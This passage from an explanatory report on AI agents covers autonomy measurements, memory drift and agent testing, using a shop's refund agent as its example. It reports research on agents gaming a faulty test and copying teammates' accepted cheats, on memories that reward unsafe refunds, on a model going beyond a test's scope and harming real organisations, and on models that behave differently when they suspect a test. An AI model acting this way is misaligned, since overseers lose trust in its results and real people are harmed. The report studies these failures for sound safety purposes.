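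Results from real work are lower. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general capability index and compared them with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

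Naam compares an extrapolation with a measurement, and researchers may delegate some tasks that nobody could complete. But he is right that benchmark tasks are tidier than daily work, and METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The in-house figures also suggest that a task's length is a weak predictor of success, because agents that complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks apparently fail at many short ones. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models.

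### Measuring practice

Anthropic studied Claude Code's autonomy in practice by timing its turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user, so it can include many cycles of the loop between model and harness. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

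The same study shows how much permission users gave. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

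The agent's own behaviour limits its autonomy too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls made through its API, the interface that lets customers' software use its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. They also describe single actions rather than whole sessions, because Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls from the same session.

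The longest turns in Claude Code are not directly comparable with METR's horizons, because a turn measures how long the agent ran, while a horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, and the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same piece of work. The settings also differ, since METR's agents work without human interaction and their mistakes have no real consequences, whereas Claude Code pauses to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

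Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The best evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more to do. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is weaker evidence of unused ability, because the models were improving at the same time.

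Newer data show heavier use but not how much of it is unsupervised. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, running to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure doesn't separate time spent steering the agent from time spent leaving it alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems. Parallel sessions make turn length a poorer measure of supervision, because someone who divides their attention equally among four agents can watch each for only a quarter of the time, even if every turn is short.

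### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed agent products and research and examined how the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety change as a system gains autonomy. They concluded that more risks arise as people give up more control.

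One reason is that errors build on each other. A person can correct the label if the refund agent's model only mislabels an email, but if it selects the wrong order, refunds it and then writes to the wrong customer, each step makes the mistake harder to undo. Another reason is that an outsider who hijacks an agent may get it to hand over private information, and users who trust the agent too much make the harm worse. Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. They also see no value in AI agency itself that would offset these risks, because AI systems aren't known to have the mental states philosophers usually associate with agency. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

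Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that full autonomy isn't a desirable goal unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for work so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors.

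The risk of an agent's actions depends partly on the task, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension implies. In Anthropic's data, Claude rated groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine monitoring of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' claim that giving up more control over a given system increases risk, because they come from different tasks. Moving the sodium with less supervision would presumably be more dangerous.

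The best reply to the recommendation to keep "some" human control is that weak control may achieve very little. Feng and colleagues warn that users who approve too many actions may stop paying attention to them. They add that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same risk as an L5 agent that can earn it alone. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents effectively and intervene. However, Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence comes mainly from software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test. It acknowledges that checking an agent's work may be much harder in law or medicine.

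Mitchell and colleagues make a strong case against systems with no enforced limits, and this reply doesn't defend full autonomy. They also never ask for approval of every action. But their scale uses the label "fully autonomous agent" for any system whose model writes and runs new code, which would include Codex and Claude Code even when they operate within strict limits. The limits matter more than whether the model writes code. For example, the shop could safely let its refund agent write a script to search a read-only copy of its order records, provided the script couldn't reach the payment system or send data outside the shop.

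## How agents change while in use

The shop's refund program behaves the same way until someone edits its rules. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the program keeps sending 45-day-old claims to staff until a programmer changes the number.

The model that labels emails doesn't change by itself either, but its accuracy can fall because of drift, when the world no longer matches the data the model learned from. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, the model may mislabel emails about renewals even though its parameters haven't changed. (Goal drift, in which an agent departs from its instructions, is a separate problem.) A pipeline breaks when the format of its inputs changes. If the shop adds a letter to its order numbers, a lookup step written only for digits will find nothing.

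An agent can behave differently on Tuesday because of what it did on Monday, even with the same model and code. This adaptation can make the agent better or worse. Ordinary programs also carry data over, as the payroll program does with its running totals, but its programmers decided what those totals would affect. The model writes an agent's notes in prose, and a note can influence any later decision for which the harness loads it. Foster points out that this continuity makes agents harder to audit or upgrade while they are running. Notes can also drift out of date, as when a note gives the returns period as 30 days and the shop then extends it.

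### From one message to new parameters

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as having four parts that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. They write a change as

θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Here θ is the four parts before a task, τ is the agent's trajectory, *r* is the feedback it receives, and θ′ is the four parts after it finishes the task. New information in the context can change what an agent does without changing any of the four parts. The table starts with that case and ends with the most lasting change.

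| Change | What it leaves behind | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information in the context | Messages and tool results, until the run ends | Anyone with access to the trace | Start a fresh run |
| Notes or memory | Text that later runs can load | The deployer, and users if the product shows it to them | Correct or delete the note, then check the runs it influenced |
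| Instructions or code the agent wrote | Files that later runs follow or execute | The deployer, with a programmer's help for code | Remove the file or restore an earlier version |
| Retraining on records of use | New parameters | Whoever holds the parameters, though nobody can simply read what they encode | Restore the old parameters or train again |

Even brief changes can matter a lot. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, as one continuous run or a series of fresh starts. The continuous run stayed ahead given the same total time, so the agent was benefiting from its earlier work and not just from more attempts.

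Memory is the easiest lasting change to inspect, if the product keeps good records. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export and manage. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can list past versions, redact their contents, or return to an earlier version. They can also make a memory store read-only, so that agents can use it but not add to it.

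Agents can also write "skills", which are folders of instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular kind of task. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three agents write skills and then use them. The agents' success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, whereas skills curated by experts raised the rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The agents diverted needed effort from the task to writing skills, failed to find some of the skills they had written, and followed some instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

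This was a demanding test because the agents could not revise their skills. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tested agents on investment tasks, suggests that self-written skills may still help if agents keep, test and correct them over time. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that one skill its agent wrote for a control simulation raised accuracy on the task to 100%, but another made results worse.

Code that an agent writes for one task may be unsafe in another. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent made a tool for removing personal details from customer data and later used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify patients. In the researchers' main test of self-made tools, agents built on eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. In some cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent left out a necessary check when it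 used a sound tool.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) found that retraining improved agents more than methods that stored text and left the agents' parameters unchanged. The stored text soon stopped helping, or did harm when it didn't fit the task. But a single bad lesson is hard to remove from a model's parameters. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one small model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Restoring the old parameters would have fixed this, but it would also have erased everything useful the model had learned since.

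### One mistaken note

Suppose the shop requires a photograph of any damage. On Monday, a customer with a cracked kettle has already sent her photograph to the delivery company, so a member of staff tells the agent to refund her without asking for another. The agent does so and saves the note "Refund damaged kettles without a photo", which leaves out the reason for the exception. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the loss of such conditions as one way that agents' memories go wrong.

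On Tuesday, another customer reports a cracked kettle and sends no photograph. The harness loads the shop's policy, as it did on Monday, but now it also loads the note. The model would have asked for a photograph if it had only the policy, but the note conflicts with the policy, and the model may follow the note because it is more specific. Nobody has changed the model, the harness or the policy, but by Friday the agent has paid ten such claims, worth $400, and the customers have given it high ratings.

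Shao and colleagues observed a similar change in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. In other tests, the researchers wrote the agents' memories themselves. With these memories, leading models from 2025 often acted against the interests of the customer or the business by repeating whatever had earned good feedback. None did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour only from 71.8% to 51.4%.

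Suppose the manager finds the note on Friday and deletes it. The records of the ten refunds remain, and the agent may conclude from them that damaged kettles don't need a photograph. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction":

mistaken note → later runs → records of those runs → new mistaken note

The evidence shows an association between earlier and later faulty notes, which doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. But it is a good reason to check the records as well as the note.

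In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in conversations with a small language model that had a memory, then corrected the memory, the conversation or both a few turns later. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the conversation removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. They also found that an error could disappear from the model's ordinary replies but still appear in its answers to direct questions, so a manager who reads only recent replies might miss it.

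The shop should therefore delete the note, correct the records of the ten refunds, and restart any open conversation in which the agent has already waived the photograph. These steps would be much easier with a log linking each note to the runs that used it, but they would not recover the $400.

A correct note can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong cases. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) kept a coding agent's skills the same and changed only the range of tasks for which it retrieved them. That alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of task helped or harmed overall. Monday's note would have been accurate if it had included its reason, but still irrelevant to Tuesday's customer.

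### Gains and errors from long-term memory

Memory can make agents much better at recurring work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. After each failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. Compared with agents that had no memory, average success rose from 6.4% to 17.0% with the model Mistral Large, and from 24.8% to 39.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. The corrections in their experiment were always right, which a business can't count on. When agents using Mistral Large were told only whether they had succeeded, their average success was 10.3%.

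Errors accumulate if an agent stores its work without checking it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. It got 16.9% right with a fixed memory of 100 examples, 13.0% when it stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only runs with correct answers. The agent tended to copy the stored answer to a similar question, whether or not that answer was right. A language model was a less reliable judge of which runs to store, but using one still raised accuracy to about 31%, so an imperfect check can be much better than none.

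The lessons an agent draws from experience can make it perform worse, even when that experience is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. After it had repeatedly rewritten its lessons, one puzzle at a time, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

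In a similar test, agents managed their own memories over 400 steps. All four models improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished better than it would have without memory.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
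| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The rewriting seems to cause most of the decline, since agents that kept their raw records declined less. Wang and colleagues found the same on three other tests with three open models. Average success was 49.0% for agents that stored lessons, 53.5% for those that stored raw records, and 59.9% for those that kept the records but could draw temporary lessons from them for each task. Raw records keep growing, though, and Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually have to summarise them. Until agents do this more reliably, the shop would do better to keep its case records and have staff approve any general rule before the agent saves it.

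### Behaviour picked up from other agents

An agent can also change because of what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, whose designs and predictions were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to explain if they couldn't complete the task. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

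When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

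Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any work as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

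One explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass the test, which may be why many agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected.

Most of the influence seems to have been in the agents' context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh agent removed most of the effect, but a shared record could bring it back whenever a new run reads it.

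These results don't show how often agents in general cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and began with a planted cheat, and all involved programming. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Still, a developer who tested the OpenAI model only on its own would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

### Whether an agent with frozen weights adapts

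A sceptic could say that none of this is adaptation unless the model's weights change. On this view, the model and harness are a fixed function, and the note is just a new input.

The description is accurate, but it rules out adaptation only if the agent is defined to exclude its memory. The shop has good reason to include the memory, because the agent wrote the note as a result of its own work and used it in later runs without anyone's involvement.

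A more serious doubt is whether the agents learn anything general or just look up old answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that their agents stored rules about situations, and that the simulated customers' messages varied between attempts. The rules also helped a different model, Mistral Large, which succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5. But on their first attempt at a task, agents that had stored lessons from other tasks did about as well as agents without a memory. They had learned to handle recurring situations, which is useful in a shop but narrower than learning customer service in general.

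Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) also found limited gains in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They tested five agents on a series of related machine-learning tasks, both with files and conversation history kept from earlier tasks and with a fresh start on each task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end their lead was 1.2 points. Experience helped them find good solutions sooner but didn't consistently lead to better ones.

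Agents with frozen weights therefore adapt, though often narrowly. Even a narrow change matters to the shop, because in a test completed before Monday's note, the agent would have asked for a photograph.

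## Testing agents

The shop can't rely on a test from before Monday's note, but agents are hard to test even when nothing about them changes. The established methods for testing programs, models and pipelines each rely on something that an agent doesn't provide, such as a list of correct outputs, a fixed set of inputs or a known series of stages.

For the refund program, testers list inputs and the output the rules require for each. A request about a damaged $40 kettle delivered 30 days ago should lead to a refund, and a request about one delivered 31 days ago should go to the staff queue. One run per case is enough, because the program gives the same output each time it gets the same input.

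No rule gives the right label for every email, so developers test the labelling model on held-out examples, which are emails that staff have labelled and the model was not trained on. If the model labels 485 of 500 correctly, its accuracy on similar emails is probably close to 97%. For the pipeline, developers test the labelling step the same way, test the lookup and refund rules as ordinary code, and then run all the stages together.

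An agent has no fixed stages to check, because its course of action doesn't exist until it has a goal and a case to work on. Foster describes this as a change from functional to behavioural correctness. Roughly, testers have to judge whether the agent's conduct was acceptable, as well as comparing its result with a specification.

The agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so testers can't collect those inputs in advance. A held-out email is the same whichever model is tested, but the refund agent's fifth input may be a customer's reply to a question it asked at step four, and a different agent might have asked something else. The agent's actions also change the environment for the next test. Once it has refunded the kettle, a second run will start with the order already refunded unless the testers restore the database.

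Finally, there may be several acceptable ways to complete a task. If the first lookup finds nothing, the agent could reasonably search by the customer's name or send her an email asking for the order number. A test that required one of these would fail an agent that sensibly did the other.

### What developers test

Ordinary software testing methods still work for much of the code around the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes replacing the model with scripted replies, so that the harness receives the same input every time, and then checking the trace automatically. For example, if the refund limit is $50, a tester could script a request for a $60 refund and check that the harness rejects it. This shows that the harness enforces the limit, but not that the real model would request the right refund.

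Developers put most of their testing effort into an agent's predictable components. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined unit tests, which each check a small part of the code, in 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went into components such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% went into the part where the model plans. Only about 1% of tests covered prompts.

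Prompts need tests because the same words can have a different effect after a model update. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when its user says, "It's too dark to read." After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. Both responses are sensible, but a test that looks for an exact reply can't allow for both. Many developers therefore use looser checks, such as whether a reply contains a required item.

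Teams may evaluate an agent's decisions in ways other than unit tests. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for tests of any kind in 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87.3% of projects and tests related to security or safety in 60.5%. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of what the agent does over one or more steps. Only eight projects (5.1%) tested adversarial inputs, such as a web page containing instructions meant to redirect the agent. These figures cover only tests in public code, and don't measure how well the tests work or what teams do in private.

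Even the ordinary code has large gaps in its tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and runs the right tool. In ten popular open-source agents, the existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code. The researchers also inserted small faults into it, and the tests caught only about a third of them. The share caught ranged from 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code, which has reusable tools for simulating realistic model replies.

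The tests covered tool-call handling best, probably because each tool has an explicit format that testers can vary. They covered the code that coordinates the agent's work least well. The behavior of this code often depends on everything that has happened so far in a run. Xiong and colleagues then built a system that generates tests for it and found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Many failures that look like bad decisions by a model may therefore be ordinary software bugs.

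### Success over many steps

Small error rates can add up over a long run. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the run. The chance that a run of *m* steps succeeds is then *p*ᵐ. If *p* is 0.99 and the run has 50 steps,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a single wrong step fails the whole run, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail almost two in five 50-step runs. To succeed in 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

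These assumptions often fail, usually because errors have a common cause. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy in 1% of cases and gets every step wrong in those cases, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Each step still has a 99% chance of success, and so does the whole run. An agent can also recover from its errors, as the refund agent did when its first lookup found nothing. If it repaired nine out of ten errors before they did damage, its chance of completing 50 steps would rise to about 95%.

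The true figure can also be lower than the formula gives. If later steps are harder because the context has grown long, the agent might have a 99% chance of success at each of its first 25 steps and a 97% chance at each of the next 25, and so complete 36% of runs. The formula is a useful warning about long tasks, but testers have to measure whole runs to find out how often an agent succeeds.

### Success over repeated runs

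One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it will do it again. Testers therefore use two measures of repeated runs at the same task. pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 0.99999999 and pass^8 is only about 0.43.

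pass@*k* is appropriate when someone can recognise a success and safely discard the failures. For example, a coding agent might write eight fixes for a bug, and the project's tests might identify one that works. Refunds are different because the shop can't discard a payment to the wrong person. If eight customers send the same request, the shop needs to know pass^8, the chance that the agent handles all eight correctly.

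In practice, testers don't know *p* and have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, and *n* is at least *k*, the usual estimates are

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose two of these runs, and six of them give two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. No choice gives two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Simply squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64 for pass^2, and this shortcut is too high on average. Testers usually calculate the estimates for each task and then average them.

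Averages over tasks can hide large differences between agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. They measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on each task.

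| | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The shop could use the first agent safely if it sent the other 40% of tasks to staff, but it could not avoid the second agent's failures this way. The table assumes many runs of each task. With only five runs, the second agent's consistency score would average about 0.23, because some tasks would succeed or fail in all or most runs by chance.

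Even a test with no failures gives limited assurance. If an agent's true failure rate is *q*, its chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. An agent that passed the 300-run test could still fail up to about 100 times a month at a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month.

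Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 10⁻⁵. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. The runs would also have to resemble the agent's real work, since 300 runs of the kettle email would show little about how it handles televisions.

### Reliability of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The agents attempted each task five times.

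The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. They combined consistency, resistance to these changes, and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence into an overall reliability score.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. They tended to use similar kinds of actions each time but in different orders. Most agents handled failed tools well, but rewording the instructions changed many agents' results.

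This variation occurred even though the researchers turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as tiny rounding differences and changes in server load. Agents in ordinary use may be less consistent, because developers often keep some randomness to improve accuracy.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute, because an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score for it, which favours weak models. Testers should therefore use the consistency score only alongside the success rate.

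Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rising accuracy brought much smaller gains in reliability, which is a good reason to measure reliability directly rather than assume it will improve as models do. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents still fail at realistic tasks. The newest models they tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors that may be more reliable.

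How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews every answer, but it would be unacceptable if it paid refunds by itself.

### Grading the outcome or the trajectory

All these figures depend on how testers decide that a run succeeded. Outcome grading checks only the final state of the environment. For the kettle refund, a short program could check that the payment records contain one $40 refund to the right customer and that no other order has changed. An agent can reach this state by any route, but it fails if it reports a refund it never made.

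However, outcome grading would also pass an agent that paid without checking the customer's identity and happened to be right, even though the next customer might be a fraudster. Trajectory grading can detect this problem because it examines the steps the agent took. Its strictest form compares them with an expected sequence. Dai and colleagues found that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has tests of this sort, which check whether the agent chooses the expected tools. Such tests are useful when the order of steps matters, but they fail an agent that finds another good way to do the task.

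For most tasks, it is better to check the outcome and a few rules that every acceptable trajectory must follow. The shop's rules might require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before paying and never to request more than the price of the item. The agent could still search by name or by email address, in either order.

Rabanser and colleagues did something similar with τ-bench, using a language model to check the full traces for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases in which a customer persuaded the agent to break its policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The researchers kept these results out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They acknowledge that the language model's judgments may be unreliable.

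Answer keys can be wrong too. Earlier research found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were significantly more accurate on the other 26 tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better on those 26, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

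*Measuring Agents in Production* found that 15 of the 20 teams in its case studies had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions of an agent in live use. Among 31 survey respondents with deployed agents, 74% used people to check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. Some teams had experts review the answers that the judge model rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

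These data are from 2025, but agents are still difficult to test when their mistakes take time to appear. A coding agent's developers can run its code and find out within minutes whether it works, while a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may become apparent only later, through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

### Simulated environments

Testers usually give an agent a simulated environment because its actions could otherwise do real harm. For the refund agent, they could copy the order database, use a payment system that moves no money, and have a second language model play the customer. They can restore the same starting state before every run and include rare cases such as a fraudster with a stolen order number. But a simulated customer may be more patient or write more clearly than a real one, so a high score may partly reflect an easy simulation.

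A simulation also needs secure boundaries. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access, as was standard in its tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

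The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated, because a model could make the same mistake in deployment.

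### How the harness changes a score

A test score describes a model in a particular harness. For example, the harness that kept GPT-5.4 from finishing its item collection early more than quadrupled the model's success rate. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark and say others could give quite different results.

A simple retry rule can have a large effect on an agent's score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of single attempts, and its harness checks each result and allows up to three attempts. If the check is perfect, the attempts are independent and failed attempts do no harm, the success rate rises to 99.9%. The retries don't improve the model, but comparing this score with another model's single-attempt score could make it look better than it is.

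Researchers who want to compare models should keep the harness, tools, turn limit and number of attempts the same. Even then, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a harness tuned for one model may work badly with another. A shop choosing between two agents should instead test each in the harness the shop would use, since it will be deploying the whole agent.

The shop also has to repeat the test after replacing the model. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept older models running because newer ones could break its agent's workflow. Even if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks, 300 clean runs with the old model are at best indirect evidence about the new agent.

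### From test to deployment

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes testing before deployment as a limited snapshot of the situations an agent may meet. After testing, the shop may start selling subscriptions, or customers may phrase false claims in new ways. To estimate the failure rate on next month's emails from last month's tests, the shop has to assume that the emails will be similar to the test cases.

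Testing also relies on the agent behaving the same way in tests and in real use. But a model may suspect that it is being tested, as Mythos 5 often did when it reasoned that its targets were simulated. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

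More runs won't remove such a bias. Suppose the refund agent never failed in 300 runs but suspected a test in 270 of them. If those 270 runs were uninformative, only the 30 without suspicion would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use would be about 10%, not 1%. This is a worst case, because suspicion may not change how the agent handles refunds. But the tester needs some evidence of that before using the 1% figure.

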